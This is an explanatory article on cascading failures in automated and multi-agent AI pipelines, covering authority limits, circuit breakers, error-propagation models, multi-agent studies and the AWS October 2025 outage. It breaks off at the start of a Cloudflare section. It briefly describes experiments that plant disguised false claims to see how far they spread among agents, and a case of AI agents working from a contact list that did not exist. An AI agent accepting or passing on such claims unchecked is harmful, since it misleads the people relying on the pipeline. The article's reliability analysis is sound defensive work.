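# Containing cascading failures in automated decision pipelines: authority limits and intervention controls

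## What is a cascading failure in an automated decision pipeline?

An automated decision pipeline is a set of software components in which one component's output becomes another's input or triggers its action, without a person deciding at every step. Some components are ordinary programs that follow fixed rules. Others are AI agents, which are built around a large language model and repeatedly plan a step, carry it out with the available tools and observe the result. A cascading failure, or cascade, happens when a failure in one component causes failures in others, so that the harm exceeds what the first component could have done alone.

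Engineers contain cascades by limiting in advance what each component may do without approval, and by building controls that pause, isolate, stop or reverse a component's actions once something goes wrong.

### A retailer's refund pipeline

An imaginary online retailer handles complaints with four AI agents. The intake agent reads a customer's message and writes a short record with the order number, the product and the category of complaint. The claims agent checks the record against the refund policy and decides whether to approve the claim and how much to refund. The refund agent pays the customer. The stock agent counts approved claims by product, and when a product has too many defect claims, it cancels the next order with the supplier and buys a substitute.

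| Component | Input | What it can do without approval | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake agent | Customer's message | Write the complaint record | 1 (claims agent) |
| Claims agent | Complaint record | Approve or reject a claim, set the sum | 2 (refund agent, stock agent) |
| Refund agent | Verdict | Pay out up to the price of the order | 0 |
| Stock agent | Verdict | Cancel and place supplier orders | 0 |

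The third column gives each component's decision authority, the set of actions it can carry out without further approval. Fan-out is the number of components that directly receive a component's output. Authority is a poor guide to how much damage a component can start. For example, the intake agent cannot spend money, but every payment and supplier order depends on its record.

Coupling is the degree to which one component's behaviour depends on another's. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, counts structured software calls, plain-language messages and shared file systems as links between agents. Links differ in how much time and checking they allow. The refund agent is tightly coupled because it pays within seconds of a verdict. The stock agent processes the day's verdicts at night,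 so an employee who spots a mistake at noon can still correct it before it reaches any supplier.

This retailer is somewhat ahead of common practice. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and as of mid-2026 they had not seen a company deliberately connect agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. In customer-facing systems that do chain agents, a router typically hands the query to a specialist agent once, and often only one agent is active at a time. Pipelines of conventional software are far older and more common.

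*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between fault, error and failure, which are near-synonyms in everyday speech. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

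Suppose that on Tuesday an employee edits the intake agent's instructions and adds a bad example that treats late deliveries as defective goods. The edit is a fault, and it stays dormant until someone complains about a late delivery. On Thursday a customer writes that her kettle came a week late. The intake agent drafts a record with the category "defective", and that draft is an error. If the customer had withdrawn her complaint at that point, the error would have had no consequences, as is the case with many errors. But she doesn't, and the intake agent fails when the record goes to the claims agent.

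The pipeline has not failed yet. Avižienis and colleagues explain that a component fails when an error reaches its output, but the error remains internal to the larger system. The retailer loses nothing until the refund agent pays or the stock agent cancels an order. The wrong record is an external fault for the claims agent. It produces an error in that agent's working state, then a wrong verdict, which is an external fault for the refund agent. A check at any handover could end the sequence, and whether it does depends on conditions such as how often a component accepts a wrong input.

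Here the fault is easy to identify because an employee typed it. When a language model simply misreads a message, investigators may never find a cause as definite as a bad line of instructions. The definition still applies in such cases because it allows the cause to be "hypothesized".

### Load cascades and error cascades

Cascades spread in two ways. In a load cascade, work, retries or traffic shed by a failing component overload the next one. Suppose 100 verdicts a minute reach the refund agent, which runs as two copies, each able to handle 60. One copy crashes. The other handles 60 a minute and leaves 40 unanswered, and the claims agent resends every verdict that isn't confirmed within a minute. In the second minute, 140 requests arrive and 80 go unanswered. In the third, 180 arrive. Each request also requires a lookup in the order database, which all four agents share and which can handle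 150 such lookups a minute. The third minute's requests exceed that capacity, and the intake agent, which has no part in paying refunds, stops answering customers.

In an error cascade, later components accept a wrong but well-formed output and act on it. In the example of Tuesday's edit, suppose a lorry breaks down, 300 kettles arrive late and all 300 customers complain. The kettles work, but the intake agent records all 300 as defective. The claims agent then approves a full refund of £40 for each, and the refund agent pays out £12,000. The retailer's policy for late deliveries is a £5 voucher, which would have cost £1,500 in total. That night the stock agent finds 300 defect claims against one product, cancels the next order of 2,000 kettles and buys a more expensive model.

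Staff would notice the crash within minutes but might not notice the kettle problem for weeks, because every component is meeting its own specification and its status signal shows that it is working. The claims agent applied the policy correctly to the record it received. The refund agent paid the right sum into the right account. Response times are normal and no request has failed.

The distinction between load cascades and error cascades fits the failure classes of Avižienis and colleagues, although they do not classify cascades themselves. They separate timing failures, in which a service comes too early or too late, from content failures, in which the delivered information is wrong, and they count a complete halt as both. They also separate failures that the system signals with a warning from those it does not. A load cascade consists mostly of late and halted services, which ordinary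 monitoring is built to catch. An error cascade consists of content failures, which go unsignalled unless a mechanism checks the content.

Such a check is hard to build because the complaint record itself is wrong. If the retailer compares each verdict with that record and the refund policy, all three agree. Only evidence from outside the chain, such as the customer's original message or the carrier's delivery log, would expose the mistake. Reid and colleagues call the absence of such a comparison a "task verification gap", meaning that no agent checks the system's output against the user's overall task. A detector can also raise false alarms or miss real errors.

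One mechanism can also set off the other. If the refund agent does not recognise a resent verdict as a duplicate, the retries in the load cascade cause double payments. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides on the risks of AI agents, gives an example of the reverse, in which wrong content causes an outage. A detection agent mistakes harmless network traffic for a coordinated attack. Defence agents further along the pipeline accept the alert as authoritative and escalate it through automated procedures, which isolate networks and shut services down. An investigator who looks only at the outage will search for an overload or a crash rather than a false alert.

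### Several failures with one cause

Components can also fail together without any of them passing a failure to another. Suppose all four of the retailer's agents run on the same language model, and the model's supplier updates it overnight. The new version reads 03/04 as 4 March instead of 3 April. The intake agent now misdates complaints. The claims agent, which looks up purchase dates in the order database itself, rejects valid claims as too old. The stock agent gets delivery dates wrong.

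Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Avižienis and colleagues call its first stage "multiple related errors", meaning errors that one fault causes in more than one component at once. Their example of such a fault is a burst of electromagnetic radiation.

Giving the later component a correct input distinguishes the two kinds of failure. In the kettle case, a claims agent given a correct record saying "late delivery" offers a £5 voucher, so its mistake came from an earlier component. After the model update, the claims agent misreads the purchase date even when the record is correct. Cutting the link between the intake agent and the claims agent would have contained the kettle failure, but it would not fix the date errors, which restoring the old model corrects everywhere at once.

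People confuse cascading failures with unconnected mistakes partly because the logs look alike. Each complaint passes through the intake agent before it reaches the claims agent, so even unconnected mistakes tend to appear in pipeline order, and the earliest one looks as if it caused the rest.

The other reason is that real systems often have both problems. Components that share a model are frequently linked as well, and an agent with the same blind spots as the agent before it is less likely to reject that agent's mistake. The Gradient Institute's work reflects this overlap. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models show correlated weaknesses, as a failure mode separate from cascades. The 2026 report lists model monoculture among the risk factors that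 make cascades more likely.

Buying models from different suppliers reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

### Two published definitions

The most widely circulated definition of a cascading failure in AI agents comes from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security. Its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) developed with more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners, lists cascading failures as entry ASI08. On a slide labelled "Release Candidate", Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, describes a failure in which "a single fault or malicious event propagates across interlinked agents" and chained autonomous actions amplify the harm.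 The trade publication SC Media reports that OWASP also lists observable symptoms, including rapid propagation and spread from one tenant of a shared service to another.

The Gradient Institute uses the term "cascading reliability failure" for cases where one agent passes an erroneous output to another, which accepts it as valid. The error then spreads unnoticed from agent to agent, often with broader consequences at each step.

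Both definitions cover the kettle affair, but they differ on other cases. OWASP's includes attacks, such as a complaint that a fraudster forges to trip all four agents, while the Gradient Institute's starts from unreliability. OWASP's also requires growing harm, which the Gradient Institute describes only as a frequent result. If three agents faithfully copied a wrong category into a log nobody uses, that would meet the Institute's definition but not OWASP's. A load cascade fits OWASP's definition, since a crashed copy of the refund agent is a fault that propagates. The Institute's term covers only error cascades, because it requires an erroneous output that is accepted as valid.

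The Institute's report defines cascading failures narrowly, as one of its examples shows. A contractor on a short-term job asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney, and the chatbot passes on an accurate request that omits the departure airport and cabin class. The booking agent makes its usual assumption that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. Reid and colleagues class this as a communication failure rather than a cascade, even though one component's omission led to another's mistake.

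The broader sense is more useful for containment because retries and wrong verdicts travel along the same links, so a retailer that cuts a link or caps a payment affects both. However, the evidence for ASI08 is weaker than its prominence suggests. In its launch post, OWASP insists that the ten risks are not theoretical, and it names one incident for memory poisoning and another for rogue agents. For cascading failures, it describes false signals that "cascaded through automated pipelines with escalating impact" but names no incident.

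### Limits in advance, interventions afterwards

An authority limit is a bound set in advance on the decisions a component may make, such as a cap on the size, rate or total of its payments. It applies whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. An intervention control pauses, isolates, stops or reverses a component's actions while the pipeline runs. Examples include a kill switch and a circuit breaker, which halts an activity automatically when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. Intervention controls need a signal before they can act, and error cascades often fail to produce one.

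The two families meet in a short calculation. The most the refund agent can lose is

maximum loss = payments per hour × largest payment × hours until someone stops it.

With a cap of 60 refunds an hour and £50 each, the retailer can lose at most £3,000 an hour. If staff discover the error after ten hours, the maximum loss is £30,000. Halving either cap or the time to discovery would halve that amount. But the retailer knows its caps exactly and can only guess how long an error that triggers no alert will run.

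Reid and colleagues similarly distinguish prevention controls, which act before a failure occurs, from recovery controls, which detect a failure under way and limit its consequences. Authority limits don't fit neatly into either category. A £50 refund cap doesn't make wrong verdicts less likely or detect failures. Whether it is a prevention control depends on which event counts as the failure, because the cap prevents a wrong refund of £500 but not one of £40.

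A rate cap is a borderline case between an authority limit and an intervention control. It is an authority limit because the retailer sets it in advance, at 60 payments an hour, but it works much like a circuit breaker, counting payments as they happen and blocking the sixty-first. Unlike a circuit breaker, it resets when the hour ends, and payments resume without anyone being alerted. If the retailer instead keeps payments shut off until an employee investigates, the cap is also an intervention control. Neither version would have blocked the kettle payments if the 300 complaints had arrived evenly over ten hours, because 30 an hour is below the cap.

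An approval step is also partly an authority limit and partly an intervention control. A rule that every refund above £100 must wait for a person's approval narrows the refund agent's authority whether or not anything is wrong. The person's refusal is an intervention, and it depends on them recognising the mistake. A clerk who sees only a record marked "defective" knows no more than the claims agent did and will probably approve the refund.

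## When does an error die out, and when does it spread?

An error becomes a cascade only if the components that receive it accept it. Two quantities determine how far it gets on average: the fan-out, k, and the pass-through probability, p, which is the chance that a component which receives a wrong input accepts it and passes on a wrong output. Each error then causes on average

R = k × p

new errors at the next step. Epidemiologists use the same kind of number for how many people one patient infects.

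Suppose every component feeds three others. If p is 0.5, then R is 1.5, and the expected number of errors at each step runs 1, 1.5, 2.25, 3.4 and keeps growing. If p is 0.3, then R is 0.9 and each step produces fewer errors than the one before. The expected total, counting the original error, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

which comes to 10. If p is 0.2, then R is 0.6 and the total is only 2.5. Cutting p by a third, from 0.3 to 0.2, therefore prevents three quarters of the errors. Moving the other way is just as dramatic: at p = 0.33 the expected total is 100.

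Those totals assume an endless pipeline. Real pipelines are short, and over a few handovers the threshold at R = 1 is much less sharp.

| Pass-through probability (k = 3) | R | Expected total after four handovers | Expected total with no end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 13.2 | Grows without limit |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 4.1 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 2.5 |

How far an error spreads also depends heavily on chance. With p at 0.3, all three receivers reject the error 34% of the time (0.7³), so about a third of errors spread no further and a small number cause most of the trouble. Even with p at 0.5, about 24% of errors die out by chance. An operator who has seen one or two errors die out can't conclude that R is below 1.

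The formula assumes that every component has the same fan-out and pass-through probability, that each component accepts or rejects errors independently, and that no error returns to a component it has already visited. The imaginary retailer's refund pipeline breaks the first assumption because the claims agent feeds two components and the refund agent feeds none. For such a pipeline, it is easier to multiply the pass-through probabilities along each route. If the claims agent accepts a wrong complaint record 80% of the time, and the refund agent acts on every properly formatted verdict, then a wrong record leads to a wrong payment with probability 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

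If the retailer adds a check that compares records with the customer's original message and misses a quarter of the mistakes, the probability falls to 0.2. The check's position on this route doesn't change that figure, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter, but it does affect the rest of the pipeline. A check in front of the claims agent also protects the supplier orders, while a check in front of the refund agent protects only the payments.

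The routes an error takes can branch and later rejoin. If a component reads three outputs carrying the same error and independently accepts each with probability 0.3, it accepts at least one about 66% of the time.

### Networks with loops

Many groups of agents send work back to its source. For example, a reviewer returns a draft to its writer, or every agent reads the same running conversation. An error can then pass through the same agents several times, and multiplying along a route no longer works because the route has no end.

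Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, apply a model of contagion on networks to this problem. They follow a single false claim and ask how likely each agent is to rely on it in each round of work:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β aᵢⱼ sⱼ(t))]

Here sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i relies on the claim in round t, and aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i reads agent j's output and 0 otherwise. The transmission probability β is the chance that an agent adopts the claim in a given round from reading one agent that holds it, so it has much the same role as p. The recovery rate δ is the chance that an agent that holds the claim drops it in a given round, through self-correction, an outside check or forgetting. The first part of the right-hand side covers agents that already hold the claim and keep it. The second covers agents that don't hold it and pick it up from at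 least one of the agents they read.

At the start, hardly any agent holds the claim, so every sᵢ is small. Then 1 − sᵢ is close to 1, and the chance of picking up the claim from at least one source is close to the sum of the separate chances:

sᵢ(t+1) ≈ (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + β Σⱼ aᵢⱼ sⱼ(t)

For all agents at once, each round multiplies the list of probabilities by the matrix (1 − δ)I + βA, where A is the table of all the aᵢⱼ and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged. In a network with loops, repeated multiplication soon makes one growth factor dominate, namely 1 − δ + βρ(A). The symbol ρ(A) stands for the spectral radius of A, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. It measures how fast the number of possible routes through the network multiplies with each extra step. The claim spreads at first if the growth factor exceeds 1, which means

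β × ρ(A) > δ.

Suppose the agents in three systems are equally careful, with β = 0.3 and δ = 0.5, and the systems differ only in how their agents are connected. For two agents that read each other, ρ(A) is 1. Since 0.3 is less than 0.5, the claim's prevalence falls by 20% each round. For a supervisor that exchanges messages with four workers, ρ(A) is 2, and prevalence grows by 10% each round. For five agents that all read one another, ρ(A) is 4, and prevalence grows by 70% each round.

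The condition resembles R = kp. An agent that adopts the claim holds it for 1/δ rounds on average and causes roughly βρ(A) new adoptions in each round. Each adoption therefore leads to roughly βρ(A)/δ new ones, and the claim spreads when this ratio is above 1.

The condition β × ρ(A) > δ can mislead when a pipeline has no loops. Every route comes to an end, so beyond a certain length there are no routes to count, and ρ(A) is 0. The condition can then never hold, however readily the components accept errors. This means only that an error can't sustain itself, and an error in the first component can still travel the whole length of the pipeline. In a calibration test, Xie and colleagues set up five agents in a one-way chain and planted a random codeword at one end. By the last round, 92% of the agents, averaged over 20 trials, had repeated it. If the first agent always repeats the codeword,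 that average corresponds to a pass-through probability of about 0.96 at each handover and an 85% chance that the codeword reaches the fifth agent. For a one-way pipeline, the product of pass-through probabilities is the right tool.

Even for systems with loops, Xie and colleagues describe their indicator as a heuristic and "not a deployment guarantee or calibrated risk predictor". The model uses one fixed value each of β and δ for a whole system, although both can vary with role, task and time. The fitted values of δ were also between 0 and 0.025, so close to zero that almost any loop satisfies the condition. The indicator therefore gives a designer little help in choosing between two looped layouts. The low values are unsurprising, since a random codeword contains nothing false for an agent to notice. The calibration shows that the equations describe how text travels through a group of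 agents, but it is weaker evidence about how well agents judge what they read.

### Planted errors in six agent frameworks

In a test with real content, Xie and colleagues planted a plausible but outdated notice about a move to a new data source in teams of three or four agents. Each team used one of six popular frameworks, which are software libraries for creating and connecting agents. The LangChain and MetaGPT teams worked in a chain, the LangGraph and CrewAI teams had a central supervisor, and the AutoGen and CAMEL teams shared one conversation. An agent counted as having adopted the notice if its output passed the notice on or relied on it, but not if it mentioned the notice to reject it.

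In five of the six frameworks, every agent adopted the error. In LangChain, an average of 89.2% of agents did. Several teams included a reviewer or quality-assurance agent, but these agents did not reliably stop the spread.

These figures are less alarming than they look, because the notice went into the first agent's instructions. Agents are built to follow their instructions, so the first agent was almost certain to adopt the notice, and only two or three agents remained after that. In a separate experiment on the same six frameworks, Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim as an ordinary message, with 60 runs for each combination of framework, task type and form of claim. Plainly stated claims mostly died out. The share of runs that ended with a corrupted result was near zero in most combinations, although it reached 46.7% for MetaGPT on multi-step logic and calculation problems. When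 the claims were disguised, the share rose to 100% in many combinations.

The agents were connected in the same way with and without the disguise, so the difference must lie in how readily they accepted the claim. Pass-through probability depends on both the error and the agent reading it, so a designer can't measure it once and apply it to every kind of mistake. The near-zero results shouldn't reassure designers either. When the retailer's intake agent recorded late kettles as defective, the record had the right format and came from the expected sender, so an honest error of that kind is probably more like a disguised claim than a crude insertion.

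How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. In the two frameworks with a supervisor, an error planted in the supervisor, or hub, reached all agents. An error planted in a worker, or leaf, reached 9.7% of agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. The contagion model predicts the direction of this gap but not its size. In a network of one supervisor and three workers, the supervisor's position has about 1.7 times (√3) the weight of a worker's in the early growth of an error. The measured gaps were roughly tenfold in LangGraph and sixfold in CrewAI. One explanation is that a supervisor accepts less from its workers than they accept from it, which a single value of β can't represent. Another is that a worker may get its first turn late in the run, when its error has little time left to spread.

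The timing of a correction also matters. Xie and colleagues introduced a correction at step 2, 4 or 6 and measured how much polluted context, meaning earlier material that already contained the error, had built up by then. They found 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of it, respectively. They argue that a late correction has to overcome many documents that agree with one another, because later work builds on the early mistake as if it were true. This is plausible, but the measurement alone doesn't establish it, since polluted material would build up in almost any system until the error was noticed. The figures also don't show how often the corrections worked. At the retailer, an employee who corrects a complaint record before the verdict only has to change one field. If the correction comes a week later, the retailer has to recover payments and call a supplier.

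It is unclear how far these rates apply to current models. Xie and colleagues do not name the language model that ran their agents in the spreading experiments. They name one commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini from 2024, but only in tests of their defence, a layer that screens messages between agents. Newer models could have a lower β because they recognise more mistakes, or a higher one in some settings because they follow instructions more faithfully. The algebra of hubs and loops doesn't depend on the model, but the percentages do, so a company would have to measure them again on its own agents.

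### Chains that correct errors

Passing work from agent to agent can also remove mistakes. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of agents on questions from ten fields. The agents used GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, and each one saw the question and all earlier answers before writing its own. The researchers split every answer into single factual claims and scored each claim from 0 to 1, with higher scores for claims the evidence supported less. In chains of three agents, the average score fell by about 36%, from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last.

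Factual accuracy, however, fell slightly over the same chains, from 0.789 to 0.769. Both results are possible because the hallucination score is an average over the claims an answer contains. An agent can improve the score by deleting a doubtful claim without supplying the correct fact, and the same edit can remove a true claim. LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, from 2024, had the lowest hallucination score of the three models, while the newer GPT-5.3 was faster but hallucinated more.

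The contrast with Xie and colleagues' planted notice probably comes from what the later agents could know. A later agent in Jamshidi and colleagues' chains could see the original question, and the answer was often general knowledge it had learned in training. But an agent cannot use general knowledge to determine whether a particular company has moved its data. The retailer's claims agent has the same problem, because it sees the word "defective" but cannot inspect the kettle.

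Reid and colleagues describe a similar divide between kinds of work. In software engineering, programs can verify outputs and errors surface quickly. Long-horizon planning has no ground truth to check a plan against, and early errors compound over every later step.

A later agent can also spoil something that was right, which the R = kp model leaves out. Barrak's 2025 study of pipelines with a planner, an executor and a critic measured both a repair rate and a harm rate for the agents. Let e be the share of answers that are wrong before a review, r the chance that the reviewer repairs a wrong answer, and h the chance that it spoils a right one. The share wrong afterwards is

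e × (1 − r) + (1 − e) × h.

Suppose 20% of the first agent's answers are wrong and the reviewer repairs 30% of those. If it spoils 5% of the right answers, the share wrong falls to 18%. If it spoils 10%, the share rises to 22%, and the retailer would do better without the review. The reviewer helps only when r × e is greater than h × (1 − e), where e is the share of answers that are wrong before review, r is the share of wrong answers it repairs, and h is the share of right answers it spoils. The more accurate the first agent is, the larger r must be relative to h. It must be more than four times h when 20% of answers are wrong, and more than nineteen times h when 5% are wrong.

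In the largest comparison of team structures, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task set and team structure, giving single agents and teams the same computing budget. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results. The agents in a decentralised team debate with one another, and a hybrid team has an orchestrator plus some direct contact between agents.

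The study's best-known numbers are its error-amplification factors, which are 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised teams. The factor estimates how much extra computation results from coordination failures, based on the text the agents produce along the way. It does not mean that independent agents make 17 times as many mistakes.

| Team structure | Error-amplification factor | Mean success rate | Failure rate relative to a single agent |
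|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

The last column is calculated from the success rates. Kim and colleagues' own range for the ratio of task failures is about 1.1 to 1.3. By either calculation, the difference in completed work is small compared with the difference in the amplification factors.

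A simple bound confirms that the factor of 17.2 can't be a ratio of failure rates. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) considers n agents that work on separate parts of a task, where each fails independently with probability p and any uncorrected error makes the whole task fail. The task then fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most n × p, or n times the failure rate of one agent. Kim and colleagues' main analysis covers teams of up to four agents, so a ratio of 17.2 would be impossible under these assumptions. If an orchestrator checks the agents' work and catches a share d of the errors, the team fails at most n × (1 − d) times as often as one agent. A team of four whose orchestrator catches three quarters of the errors therefore fails no more often than a single agent.

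Another reason for caution about the amplification factors is that they had no significant effect of their own on performance (p = 0.658) when Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to their results. They attribute the differences between team structures mainly to efficiency and overhead. Their breakdown of errors also shows no coordination failures in independent teams, because those agents never coordinate. This is hard to reconcile with a factor that is supposed to measure work caused by such failures.

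Other results in the study support checking more firmly. Having agents verify one another's work reduced factual errors by 22.7% on average, and by 31.4% on financial analysis, where structured numerical outputs make verification easier. Independent teams made 4.6% more errors than a single agent. Centralised teams left out necessary context in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents.

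The effect of using a team of agents depended on the task. Centralised teams raised success on financial analysis by 80.8% relative to a single agent, because agents could study regulatory news and company filings in parallel. On Minecraft planning tasks, where each step depends on the one before, every team structure lowered success, by 39% to 70%. Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. Kim and colleagues attribute this to coordination overhead, but it also fits the balance between the errors teammates fix and the harm they do, since stronger models leave fewer errors to fix.

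### When components share the same errors

All the calculations so far assume that each component's judgement is independent, and redundancy relies on that assumption most heavily. If three models each give a wrong answer 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong at most 2.8% of the time. Suppose instead that 6% of all questions fool all three models at once, and that their remaining errors are independent. Each model is still wrong 10% of the time, but the majority is now wrong up to 6.5% of the time. Adding more models that the same questions fool would not bring the figure below 6%.

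Such overlap seems to be common. In the evaluation that Reid and colleagues cite, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. At 60% agreement, a pipeline that raises an alarm when two models' answers differ would miss three out of five cases where both are wrong, and the alarm matters most in those cases because neither answer is usable.

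Correlated errors also distort measurements of p. Suppose the retailer tests its claims agent on mistakes that employees made up. The agent rejects 80% of them, so the retailer concludes that p is 0.2. In operation, however, the claims agent receives the intake agent's mistakes. If both agents run on the same model, the claims agent is likely to misread an ambiguous date or an unusual complaint in the same way, and for those mistakes p may be close to 1. A fair test has to use real errors from the upstream component.

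There is only modest evidence that mixing models from different suppliers reduces shared mistakes. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on a web-research task. Mixed teams with an orchestrator scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up entirely of the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated gained 2 points, largely because of the stronger model. These tests measured overall success rather than shared mistakes, so they show the loss in performance more clearly than any reduction in those mistakes.

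Using a mix of models does not always stop an error from spreading. In AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, agents built on different developers' models pursue goals together. The agents worked with a 93-person contact list that did not exist. Different training helps when two models can each work out an answer and compare results, but it helps much less when the claim concerns a file that only one agent says it has seen, because the others have nothing to check it against. Any of them could have settled the matter by asking for the file. One episode can't show how often mixed groups fail this way, but it does show that they still need somebody to check the facts.

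### How retries multiply

Load cascades grow through repeated requests, so nobody has to believe anything false. Suppose the retailer's claims agent calls the refund agent, which calls a payment service, which looks up the order in the database. Each of these three layers makes up to four attempts before it reports a failure to the layer above. If the database stops answering, the payment service tries four times and gives up. The refund agent then calls the payment service again, which sets off four more lookups, and so on up the layers. A single verdict ends up causing

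4 × 4 × 4 = 64

requests to the database. Four attempts is a reasonable rule for any one layer, and an engineer who inspects a single component would find nothing wrong with it. At 100 verdicts a minute, the three layers together can generate 6,400 lookups for each minute's work, against a database that can handle 150 a minute. If only one layer retried, the figure would be 400.

The multiplication is easy to miss in testing, because it appears only when nearly every attempt fails. If each attempt fails independently with probability f, the expected number of requests per verdict is

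1 + f + f² + … + f⁶³ = (1 − f⁶⁴)/(1 − f).

The average number of requests per verdict follows the same series as for error cascades, with the failure rate f in place of R and a cut-off at 64 terms. Each verdict causes an average of 2 requests when 50% of attempts fail, 10 at 90%, 47 at 99%, and 64 in a complete outage. Engineers who tested the pipeline by making half the lookups fail would see retries double the load, and could underestimate the load during a more severe failure.

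In an overload, however, attempts do not fail independently, because they all go to the same database. More attempts raise the failure rate, which produces more attempts. If the database kept answering 150 lookups a minute, it would still clear the backlog, since the real demand is only 100. But it may spend much of its time on lookups that have already timed out. If it then delivers fewer than 100 useful answers a minute, the backlog grows, and the overload can continue long after engineers have repaired the original fault.

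## How have automated software systems brought one another down?

Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, repaired a fault at 2:25 a.m. on 20 October 2025, two hours and 37 minutes after it appeared. The outage continued for almost twelve more hours because other systems had fallen behind and couldn't catch up.

### AWS, October 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to DynamoDB, a database service in northern Virginia on which many other AWS services depend. A program that needs DynamoDB first looks up its address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. Two kinds of automated component keep DynamoDB's entries up to date. A Planner monitors the machines that share the incoming traffic and periodically writes a plan listing which of them to use. Three Enactors copy the plans into the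 directory, each running independently in a separate group of data centres so that updates continue if one fails.

Shortly before midnight, two Enactors got in each other's way:

1. The first Enactor picked up a plan and checked that it was newer than the one in force. Unusual delays then held up its work on several addresses.
2. Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer plans, and the second Enactor quickly applied one of them to every address.
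3. The first Enactor, still relying on its earlier check, overwrote DynamoDB's new plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor ran its usual clean-up, which deletes very old plans. It deleted the plan that the first Enactor had just put into force, and DynamoDB's entry became empty.
5. The missing plan left the system in an inconsistent state, in which no Enactor could apply another plan. People had to repair it by hand.

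Engineers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which process acts first. The first Enactor had the authority to write a plan based on an outdated check, and the clean-up process had the authority to delete a plan still in use. Either a second check at the moment of writing or a rule against leaving a live address empty would have stopped the sequence.

The failure then spread to EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. A management system holds a lease on each physical server and renews it by checking the server every few minutes. Those checks need DynamoDB, so leases began to expire. Existing virtual servers kept running, but AWS couldn't place new ones on physical servers whose leases had expired.

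When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 am, the management system tried to renew the leases. It had so many to renew that requests timed out before it could complete them, and each timeout queued another attempt. AWS calls this "congestive collapse".

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a manager can set up 100 leases a minute, a request expires after five minutes, and 2,000 servers ask at once. The manager reaches 500 in time. The other 1,500 requests expire, and 1,500 new ones join the queue behind them. If the manager still works through the expired requests first, that takes 15 minutes, by which time the new ones have expired too, so the manager stays busy but sets up no more leases. If someone empties the queue and admits 100 requests a minute, the remaining servers all have leases 15 minutes later.

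AWS's engineers did much the same. They had no established procedure for this situation, and several other measures failed. At 4:14 am they throttled incoming work and began restarting selected managers, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 every physical server had a lease.

The backlog then moved to the system that sends network settings to new virtual servers. Many of these servers started without a working connection, which caused false alarms in the health checks on AWS's load balancers, which distribute traffic. Automation removed healthy machines after a failed check and restored them after the next successful one. The constant switching overloaded the health-check system. Its delays triggered an automatic failover, which took more working capacity out of service. Engineers stopped this at 9:36 am by turning off the automatic failover.

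This load cascade also included an error cascade. The website where customers report problems moved to another region, as designed. It could also bypass a subsystem that supplies account details if that subsystem failed to respond. Instead, the subsystem returned invalid data, and the website locked out legitimate users.

The original fault accounted for only 18% of the outage's 14 hours and 32 minutes. Most of the harm was limited to one region, northern Virginia. However, Redshift, a data-analysis service, looked up user groups through that region for all its customers, so customers worldwide could not use one kind of login for about an hour and a half.

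AWS disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race. It also promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove during a failover, test the lease-recovery process, and base throttling on queue length. The limit on capacity removal is an authority limit on a safety mechanism that could previously remove capacity customers needed.

### Cloudflare and Google Cloud, 2025

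Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and filtering out attacks. One of its filters uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model needs a "feature file", which lists the request characteristics it uses. Bots change their behaviour quickly, so Cloudflare refreshes the file every few minutes, as Computer Weekly explains.

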